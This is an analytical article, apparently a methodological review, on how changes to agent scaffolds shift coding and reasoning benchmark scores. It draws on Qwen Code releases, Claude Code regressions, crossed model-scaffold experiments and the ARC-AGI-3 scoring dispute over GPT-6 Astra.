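| Largest rise in score from one release to the next | 7 points | about 7 points |
| Gap between the best and worst scores of 35 releases | 16 points | about 10 points |
| Gap between the highest and lowest share of tasks with a patch | 42 points | at most about 21 points |

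A 7-point rise is two standard deviations of the difference between releases. That would be borderline evidence of a real improvement if it came from a single comparison chosen in advance. But across 34 steps from one release to the next, the largest rise would be about 7 points even if all the changes were random.

The 16-point gap between the best and worst scores is harder to explain by chance. It would fit a total standard deviation of about 3.8 points, which leaves a standard deviation of roughly 2.9 points for real differences between releases. This estimate is rough because it uses only the two most extreme scores. With the higher noise figure of 3.4 points, the expected gap from noise alone would be 14 points.

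The share of tasks in which the agent submitted any patch is better evidence of a real scaffold effect. It ranged from 52% to 94% across releases, a spread of 42 points. Run noise alone, even at its greatest possible level, would be expected to produce a spread of no more than about 21 points. Scaffold updates clearly changed what the agent did, although they had a much smaller effect on the number of correct patches.

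If no single rise exceeded the noise but the whole range did, the real changes must have come as drops or built up over several releases. An evaluator who compares each release only with the one before could miss gradual change, because every difference could look like noise while the score drifts far from where it started.

All these estimates come from the same 50 tasks. Wang distinguishes run noise from the noise due to the choice of tasks, which repeated runs cannot reduce. We can therefore be less certain that a release is better at fixing bugs in general than that it did better on these tasks.

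### Tracing changes to particular edits

Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code changes behind several of the shifts. Version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code came out one day after version 0.1.4. The model solved 26% of the tasks with each release, but tokens per task rose by 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6. Version 0.1.5 merged six pull requests. One rewrote the three tools that search for files and text, and another changed how the scaffold formats tool output before returning it to the model.

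Both edits could plausibly have increased token use. But the researchers linked them to the increase by reading the code and did not test each edit alone, so how much each contributed is unknown. The equal scores are weak evidence that the edits left accuracy unchanged, because the difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The true scores could easily be 5 points apart in either direction.

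The researchers' main example of an improvement is the move from v0.5.0 to v0.5.1, when the score rose from 27% to 34% and token use rose by 14%. This release included a five-line change to the default sampling settings and an option to write tool definitions in a different schema format. The researchers suggest that the new settings may have improved the model's reasoning.

Sampling settings can have effects of this size. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, under the same scaffold. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored about 63.5% at both temperatures tested. A change of sampling defaults could therefore raise one model's score without changing another's. But the 7-point rise in v0.5.1 is no larger than the largest step expected by chance, and the same release also introduced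 the schema option.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for v0.5.0. It reports a score of 27% in one place and 32.5% in another, where it says the score fell from 39.4% for v0.4.1. It also gives token use as both 450,000 and 561,000. The 27% score fits the design better, because each release's score is based on 100 attempts and should be a whole percentage. The 39.4% score would also exceed the stated maximum of 39%. If 32.5% were correct, the improvement in v0.5.1 would shrink to 1.5 points.

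The 139% token increase that the paper's discussion gives for v0.1.5 also conflicts with the token counts. The jump to 34% in v0.5.1 is not unique, because v0.3.0 also gained 7 points, from 26% to 33%. Token use more than doubled in v0.3.0, which included a 14,550-line rewrite of the program's input and output and new system prompt text to support other languages. These errors matter more for claims about individual releases than for the overall pattern, which is based on all 35.

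### What software tests and release notes missed

Every example of degradation that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe had passed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code's more than 300 unit tests, along with its integration and end-to-end tests, check whether the program works as intended, but none runs the agent on benchmark tasks or fails when token use rises. A rewritten search tool can return correct results, and so pass its tests, while leading the model to make three extra calls per task.

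This gap probably exists because full benchmarks take so long to run. The experiment's 3,500 attempts took several weeks of computing, and Qwen Code's developers were merging about 20 commits a day, so they could not have run a full benchmark for each one.

It would be cheaper to re-test only the releases that look risky. Ben Sghaier and colleagues checked whether 22 characteristics of a release, including its size, the number of contributors and the proportion of bug fixes, could serve as warning signs. When they compared each release with the one before, none of the 22 was significantly related to the change in score. Across all releases, those with a larger share of new features tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.438, p = 0.0075). That p-value appears to be uncorrected for the number of characteristics tested, and would be about 0.055 with the correction method the researchers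 name.

They also looked at which part of the code had changed, and found thin evidence for their conclusion that edits to the layer that communicates with the model are especially risky. In releases that mostly added code to that layer, the score tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.336 that shrank to −0.221 after allowing for the size of the release. Rewriting the user interface had a stronger negative correlation with the score, −0.391, yet the researchers interpret it as an improvement. Interface code should have little influence on an automated bug-fixing run, so such a large correlation suggests that chance could have produced both results.

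Lin and colleagues' editing agent had the same difficulty with individual tasks. So far, neither the author's expectations nor the type of release has reliably predicted which scaffold updates will change a score.

### The limits of one scaffold and one model

Because the researchers kept the model fixed, the large differences in token use and patch submission must come from the scaffold or its settings. "Qwen Code" without a version number is therefore an incomplete description of a test. The size of the effect may differ with other models, scaffolds and tasks. Qwen3-Next activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and a more capable model might handle a longer prompt or an awkward tool better. A different scaffold might have varied less between releases, and all the tasks were bug fixes in Python projects.

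The flat trend may be specific to the one model tested. Developers often adjust a scaffold to suit the newest models, so later releases of Qwen Code may have improved results for models that this experiment did not include. Many edits, such as support for other languages, also had nothing to do with benchmark scores, so the flat trend does not mean that six months of development achieved nothing. Testing the early and late releases with both an older and a newer model would show whether the scaffold and the models had improved together.

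### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, a similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Users complained for about six weeks that its quality had declined, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the models. The models' API was unaffected.

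| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

In the new line of the system prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

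Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop, and one bad result from a broad set of evaluations could be partly chance, though this is less likely because both models showed the drop. Anthropic reports only "slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests for the reasoning-effort change, and gives no measured drop for the deletion bug. The incident is therefore better evidence of how scaffold changes go unnoticed than of how much they reduce performance.

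Anthropic released the prompt change on the same day as Opus 4.7, because the new model tended to write at length. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 15 April and Opus 4.7 on 17 April would have changed both the model and the system prompt. If the line did reduce scores, the comparison would have understated the new model's advantage.

The deletion bug shows that even frequent benchmark runs can miss a fault. Anthropic had intended to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but the scaffold kept clearing it at every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier edits. The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. An automated benchmark run rarely sits idle for an hour, so it would probably never have triggered the bug.

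Some Anthropic staff were also not using the version that customers had. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact public build, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt. The three changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that outside developers use to build their own agents. An evaluator who built a test scaffold on the SDK could therefore have picked up the changes without editing their own code.

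## Experiments that cross several models with several scaffolds

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested only one model under many releases of Qwen Code, so their results can't show whether the releases would have affected another model's scores in the same way. A crossed design can show this because it runs every chosen model under every chosen scaffold, producing a full grid of scores B(M, H). Across published grids, the scaffold's effect on a model's score ranges from too small to distinguish from noise to more than 20 points.

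### Five models under three scaffolds on GAIA

Questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question. Starace publicly registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

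The baseline scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out with tools, and then accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

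The table shows the Level 2 scores in per cent. Where there are two figures, the first counts runs stopped by a particular software error as wrong answers, and the second excludes those runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 / 50.7 | 22.5 / 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 / 74.4 | 59.7 / 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 / 83.7 | 65.5 / 82.4 |
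| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The scaffold effect is largest for Opus, at 28 points if the stopped runs are excluded and 14 points if they are counted as wrong.

The error came from Anthropic's web-fetch tool, which began to return an error code that Anthropic's software development kit did not recognise. The scaffold then sent the malformed result back with its next request, which Anthropic's API rejected, ending the run. This happened in 314 runs, all with Claude models under the two newer scaffolds. ReAct was unaffected, presumably because it used a different browsing tool.

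Neither way of handling these runs isolates the scaffold's effect. Counting them as wrong penalises the two newer scaffolds for a fault in Anthropic's software. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other runs. That is doubtful, because the error tended to occur after Inspect, the evaluation framework, had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long history, and long runs are often on hard questions. The true gap for Opus is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

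Whether the fault lay outside the scaffold is also debatable, since trimming the history is one of a scaffold's jobs. In an appendix, Starace attributes the 314 failures to agent loops that stopped at the tool error after a patch had fixed the crash itself. If that is right, the scaffolds failed to recover from an ordinary tool error, and 14 points is the better estimate.

The second flaw is that ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It ran with the tools that came with Inspect's version of GAIA, including a browser that keeps its state between calls, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The 28-point figure, like any comparison with ReAct, therefore combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

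The planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's Level 2 scores with the two scaffolds differ by 4 points, or 1 point without the stopped runs, and neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Haiku scored 20 or 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-executor. Haiku may do badly with planner-executor because nothing in that scaffold corrects a poor plan once it has been written, whereas a rater can send the work back.

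Starace turned reasoning mode off for every model, contrary to the registered plan, because pilot runs showed unpredictable costs. A planning or reviewing step may help more when a model can't reason at length first, so the effects could be smaller in normal use. Starace also had to patch local copies of Inspect and Anthropic's SDK, and upgrading either package removes its patch. A record listing only the package versions would therefore omit the patches used to produce the scores.

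Starace's main measure is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's. It cannot be negative, so random variation between runs inflates it. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, it is 6 points with a 95% interval that excludes zero, but the interval for the difference between every pair of scaffolds includes zero.

### Splitting a grid into model and scaffold effects

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, researchers ran three models under each of three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then repeated the whole experiment once. They wanted to test their claim that, on long tasks and among comparable frontier models, scaffolds often account for more of the variation in scores than models do.

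The minimal scaffold sends the entire history with each request, describes its tools at length, and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold compresses the history, retrieves earlier steps that look relevant, shortens the tool definitions, and retries after timeouts and similar errors. The full scaffold adds a self-check after every step, a detector for repeated actions, and the ability to return to an earlier state. The scores, in per cent, are averages of two runs:

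| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The variance of the nine scores divides exactly into three parts. The first is the variance of the three model averages, the second is the variance of the three scaffold averages, and the third is whatever remains. The remainder contains run noise as well as the interaction between model and scaffold. In squared percentage points, the published scores give:

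```
variance of all nine scores       19.04
variance of the model averages     0.56
variance of the scaffold averages 16.67
remainder                          1.81   (19.04 − 0.56 − 16.67)
```

Scaffolds account for about 88% of the variance in this grid and models for about 3%.

The paper summarises the same scores as a ratio of 7.8. This is the variance across scaffolds, averaged over models (18.48), divided by the variance across models, averaged over scaffolds (2.37). Both figures include the remainder of 1.81, so the ratio counts the interaction as both a scaffold effect and a model effect. Without the remainder in either figure, the ratio would be about 30.

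Both ratios largely reflect which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. They picked the three models because these were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, which makes the denominator small by design. They designed the scaffolds to differ in several ways at once. If the three models' averages had been spaced 5 points apart, their variance would have been 16.67, the same as the scaffolds'. The researchers limit their claim to comparable models and do not present 7.8 as a universal figure.

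With so small a denominator, run noise matters. It can be estimated from the two repeats, which the paper gives in an appendix. In all nine combinations of model and scaffold, the two scores differ by at most 1 point, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for a single run. The rate at which Qwen Code's results changed between runs implies about 2.5 points for a run of 100 tasks. The two estimates lead to very different conclusions:

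| Part of the variance | Observed | Expected from noise, using the paper's repeats | Expected from noise, using Qwen Code's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Scaffolds | 16.67 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 1.81 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

If the noise resembled Qwen Code's, we would expect three equally good models to vary as much as these three did, and most of the remaining variance would be noise too. The ratio of 7.8 would then be weak evidence of how much models matter. If the paper's own repeats are a fair guide to the noise, the differences between models are small but real, and so is the interaction.

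The repeated runs agree surprisingly closely. Even the least noisy agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on 100 tasks. With that much noise, the chance that all nine pairs of runs would agree this closely is well under 1%. These agents may be unusually consistent, or something such as cached responses may have linked the two runs. The paper reports default API settings and doesn't explain the agreement. The scaffold effect is much larger than the noise by either estimate.

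Starace's Level 2 scores show how much a single model can change this kind of result. The table below gives the same decomposition for these scores, excluding the stopped runs.

| Models in the grid | Models | Scaffolds | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 255 | 44 | 44 |
| All except Haiku | 24 | 55 | 23 |

With all five models, the variance between models is almost six times the variance between scaffolds. Without Haiku, the scaffold variance is more than twice the model variance. Counting the stopped runs as wrong would make the model variance larger than the scaffold variance in both rows. Whether models or scaffolds matter more therefore depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes.

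### Smaller effects in other studies

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source coding agents on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Each agent attempted every task once with each of two models. They gave the three agents largely the same system prompt but kept each agent's own tools, context loading and retry rules.

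| Scaffold | Solved with Qwen 3.6 Plus, % | Solved with MiniMax M2.5, % | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 46 | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, while changing the model under one scaffold moved it by 4 to 10. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, the counts of solved tasks are up to two lower per combination of model and scaffold than these pass rates imply. With those counts, Goose would trail OpenCode by 10 points when both use MiniMax.

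The token counts differ by a factor of about 40, which Vats and Golev make their main result. But the figure for Goose looks too low. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns per task, or about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That is hardly enough for a system prompt and tool definitions, let alone the history. For OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, the researchers added up input, output and cached tokens, but Goose reported only a single total, which probably leaves out much of the text that the scaffold resends each turn. Vats and Golev accept that accounting may contribute to the gap, but consider the ratio sound. Between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose tokens they counted in the same way, the ratio is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

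*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether agents in a simulated bank obeyed its conduct rules. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases under five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. For individual models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 percentage points. The largest gap was for qwen3.8-flash-next, which handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt.

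A formal test of whether scaffold effects differ between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so Huyut describes the differences as suggestive.

Some failures were about as common under every scaffold. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. They handled between 67% and 71% of these cases correctly under all five scaffolds. The reviewer did not help, probably because it made the same mistake as the model it was checking. A tool for counting days might have helped, but the scaffolds all had essentially the same tools.

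Gringras's *Safety under scaffolding* (2026) found still smaller effects. According to Starace, it tested six frontier models in four configurations on safety benchmarks, with a sample of 62,808, and found that scaffolds had little effect when the question format stayed the same. Changing the format, for instance from multiple choice to free text, changes the test, so researchers who change format and scaffold together can mistake one effect for the other. Huyut adds that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's safety scores.

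A small share of variance does not always mean a small effect. When each outcome is a pass or a fail, most of the variance comes from differences between individual questions. If two scaffolds pass 46% and 54% of their questions, that 8-point difference would account for less than 1% of the variance in individual outcomes. Huyut reports that one scaffold in Gringras's study lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. That scaffold used map-reduce, which splits the input into pieces, processes each one and combines the results. The 88% for scaffolds in the SWE-bench grid is a share of the variance among nine averages, so it is not comparable with Gringras's 0.5%.

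At the other extreme, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a shift of up to 27 points on τ-bench. The researchers ran three models under the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds, but each combination attempted 15 tasks once each, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. The difference between two such scores can have a standard deviation of up to 18 points from run noise alone, and the 27-point shift was the largest of 18 possible comparisons. None of the paper's significance tests found an effect, and the researchers present the figures only as estimates.

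The same paper attributes 2.9% of the variance in individual outcomes to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model, and concludes that the scaffold matters more on this grid. With so few runs, chance alone could be expected to produce shares of up to about 1.7% for the scaffold and 1.1% for the model, so it is uncertain which of the two matters more.

### Why the size of the effect varies

Task length is one likely reason. On a question that needs a single reply, the scaffold does little beyond assembling the prompt. On a long task, it also controls what earlier information the model can use, how errors are reported to it and when it stops. Gringras's benchmarks consist of questions and answers, whereas Starace's ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2.

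Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Vats and Golev's agents typically took 18 to 27 turns, yet their pass rates barely depended on the scaffold. When the stopped runs in Starace's experiment are counted as wrong, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grew from 6 points at Level 1 to 17 at Level 2 for Gemini, but shrank slightly for Haiku, from 23 to 20.

These grids largely leave out very long tasks. Human annotators estimated that 91 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks would take under an hour. The investment-banking tasks in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) take a banker five hours on average, and an agent may need up to 539 model calls for one of them. Scaffold effects might well be larger on such tasks, because an agent has more opportunities to lose information or stop too early, but results from shorter tasks cannot show whether they are.

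The measured effect of scaffolds also depends on how much the scaffolds differ. Vats and Golev compared three finished products, whose developers had presumably fixed most of the serious faults. The SWE-bench grid included a deliberately bare scaffold, and without it the scaffold variance falls from 16.7 to 6.7.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, found much larger gaps by testing scaffolds outside the conditions they were built for. They ran four open models of 2 to 35 billion parameters on 18 tasks on a Windows computer. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, designed for small local models, averaged 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other open-source scaffolds, designed around large cloud models and Unix shells, averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. One of these three made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs. The comparison shows that a scaffold can fail badly with an unsuitable model, but it doesn't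 show how much two suitable scaffolds would differ.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure how different two scaffolds are. The variance a study finds between scaffolds therefore describes only the scaffolds it tested. To learn how much a scaffold update might affect results, an evaluator needs a comparison of successive versions, and none of these grids includes one.

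Tasks that are too easy can also hide an effect. In Huyut's first pilot, every scaffold handled at least 97.3% of cases correctly, which left almost no room for differences. Huyut then made the cases harder, with a longer rulebook and customers who argued back, and differences between the scaffolds appeared.

Small studies can neither detect modest effects nor rule them out. At Qwen Code's level of run noise, the difference between two single runs of 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Vats and Golev measured a 2-point difference between Goose and OpenCode with Qwen, with a 95% interval from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 points in Goose's. Their data are therefore compatible with effects as large as those in the SWE-bench grid, where the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points.

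### When a new scaffold reverses a ranking

Changing the scaffold can change every score without changing the models' ranking. Two models swap places only if the new scaffold helps the lower-scoring model more than the other, by more than the gap between their scores. Reversals should therefore be common between closely matched models and rare otherwise.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports six reversals in its SWE-bench grid, out of nine comparisons (three pairs of models times three pairs of scaffolds). Six is the maximum, because each pair of models can reverse in at most two of the three scaffold comparisons. If the models were equally good, noise would put them in a random order under each scaffold, and the grid would still show six reversals about half the time.

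Three of the six reversals depend on a one-task lead in a single run. Two occur because Kimi K2.6 tied with GPT-5.4 under the improved scaffold in the first run and led by one task in the second. The third comes from GLM-5.1's one-task lead over Kimi under the minimal scaffold. The clearest change is between GLM and Kimi: GLM trails by 2.5 points under the improved scaffold and leads by 5 under the full one. If the noise is similar to Qwen Code's, that 7.5-point swing is about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence because it is the largest of nine swings.

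In Starace's Level 2 results, the number of reversals depends on whether stopped runs count as wrong or are left out. If they count as wrong, only Gemini and GPT-5.5 change places, and Opus is third under every scaffold. If they are left out, Opus is third under ReAct, first under planner-actor-rater and second under planner-executor. The other seven of the ten model pairs keep their order either way. Haiku, which is far behind the rest, is last under every scaffold.

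Ndzomga's *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (2026), a much broader study, is consistent with this. According to Starace's summary, it used 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations across eight benchmarks. Predictions of exact scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the rank order remained stable. With that many configurations, many probably have scores far enough apart that most scaffold changes wouldn't reorder them. Stability across the whole list is therefore weak evidence that the top two or three models, which are often the ones people want to compare, would keep their order.

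A stable ranking of models is of limited help to an evaluator comparing an old score with a new one, because a new scaffold can add 10 points to every model's score without changing the order.

### Whether scaffold effects shrink as models improve

Starace found that models differed in their sensitivity to the scaffold (p < 0.0001), but rejected the initial prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive because they need less help. If that prediction had held, missing scaffold records would matter less with each generation of models.

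The rejection rests mainly on the Claude models at Level 2. The table gives the difference in points between scaffolds, without the stopped runs.

| Comparison | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, best minus worst of three scaffolds | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2, best minus worst of three scaffolds | 26 | 22 | 28 |
| Level 2, the two scaffolds with the same tools | 26 | 4 | 1 |

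The scaffold effect shrinks with capability at Level 1, as predicted, but not at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap. However, the worst Level 2 scaffold for Sonnet and Opus was ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the effect again shrinks from Haiku to Opus.

The experiment therefore contradicts the prediction when the loop and the tools change together, but supports it among Claude models when only the loop changes. Perhaps a capable model needs a good search tool but not an elaborate loop. That would be consistent with the small effects Xu and colleagues found, since nearly all their tool sets included a shell.

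The other two models don't show a clear trend. Both scored higher than Opus on average, but between the scaffolds with the same tools, Gemini's Level 2 score differed by 11 points and GPT-5.5's by 4. Sensitivity to the scaffold may depend on how a developer trained a model as well as on how capable the model is, but a handful of models is too few to separate the two effects.

Very small models seem to be more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In Wang and Huang's experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 under Mingbird and 0.271 under the strongest other scaffold, a gap of 0.55. The overall averages imply that Mingbird's lead over the best other scaffold on the three larger models was at most about 0.16 on average. Most of the small model's failures under the other scaffolds were runs that stopped within two minutes, despite a time limit of at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks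 that the required files exist before it accepts that a task is finished, and larger models are more likely to check this without the scaffold's help.

Part of any such decline can come from the 100% ceiling on scores. A model that scores 85% under a poor scaffold can gain at most 15 points from a better one, while a model at 30% can gain up to 70. At Level 1 of GAIA, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all scored between 79% and 85% under every scaffold, excluding the stopped runs, so the small gaps between scaffolds may be due more to easy questions than to the models being insensitive to the scaffold. The gap between Gemini's best and worst scaffolds nearly tripled on harder questions, where scores had more room to differ.

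## Score differences seen on public leaderboards

Unlike the crossed experiments, public leaderboards rarely run every model under every scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the paper's chosen models with the same scaffold. Leaderboard scores are therefore weaker evidence of scaffold effects, but people quote them, and some of the gaps are too large to be noise.

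### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games under two scaffolds. The headline scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7% with the "Standard harness" and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter harness". They come from different reasoning settings, as the full results show:

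| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % | Gap, points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

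One model has twelve scores on one benchmark, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, but random variation between runs could hardly produce gaps of 36 to 81 points.

The two scaffolds differ in what they preserve between requests. With the Standard harness, the model's thinking carries over only in any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, and it compacts long conversations, much as Codex does. ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning, so its logs don't contain all the information available to the model.

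The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain the higher scores. On games that Astra solved under both scaffolds at the same reasoning effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The scaffold also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. Going from low to max effort added 45 points with the Standard harness and less than 1 point with the Provider Adapter, partly because of a ceiling effect. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, so an evaluator who used only the Standard harness would wrongly conclude that it needs a great deal of reasoning to play these games.

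### The dispute over the standard scaffold

OpenAI had objected to the official scaffold several weeks earlier. In July, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, although it had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

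OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold with retained reasoning and compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI also changed the history limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. It considers the two limits nearly equivalent because most of the text is game grids, where each character is one token. The test changed retained reasoning and compaction together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

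ARC Prize replied that its official scores use no provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older completions-style API that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the shared interface would have disadvantaged some providers' models more than others.

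By September, ARC Prize was using the Standard harness for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between providers, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model performs with the context management its developer designed for it. It now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

This is a sensible arrangement, though neither score measures the model alone. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, so discarding it probably hurts their performance more than that of a model not trained that way.

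### How the two scores were reported

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the scaffold in that passage. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) puts the standard score first.

Many other reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the error and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had made it. The apparent gain splits in the same way as any comparison in which both model and scaffold change:

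```
Astra, Provider Adapter − Sol, Standard       = 99.9 − 7.8  = 92.1 points

  Astra, Standard − Sol, Standard             = 62.7 − 7.8  = 54.9 points
  Astra, Provider Adapter − Astra, Standard   = 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points
```

About 40% of the apparent gain came from changing the scaffold and switching from max to high reasoning effort. The remaining 55 points are still a very large improvement. The closest available figure for Sol with the adapter's features is OpenAI's own score of 38.3% on the public games. These games seem easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them with the official scaffold, compared with 7.8% in the official result. Astra is probably far ahead under either scaffold.

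Even the like-for-like comparison assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between the tests of Sol and Astra, and ARC Prize's announcement gives no version number for it. The testing code is open source, but to check for changes, a reader would first have to find out which revision ARC Prize used for each model.

The published figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6% in an embargoed draft of OpenAI's post to 99.99% in the live version, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI told the magazine that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. In ARC Prize's results, the adapter score is 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have replaced the max-effort result with the high-effort one.

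The Next Web reports that Fortune found changes to other scores after publication. Sol's result on ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores often move in the hours before a launch because the model checkpoint, configuration, scaffold and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A stored scaffold record would make that easy.

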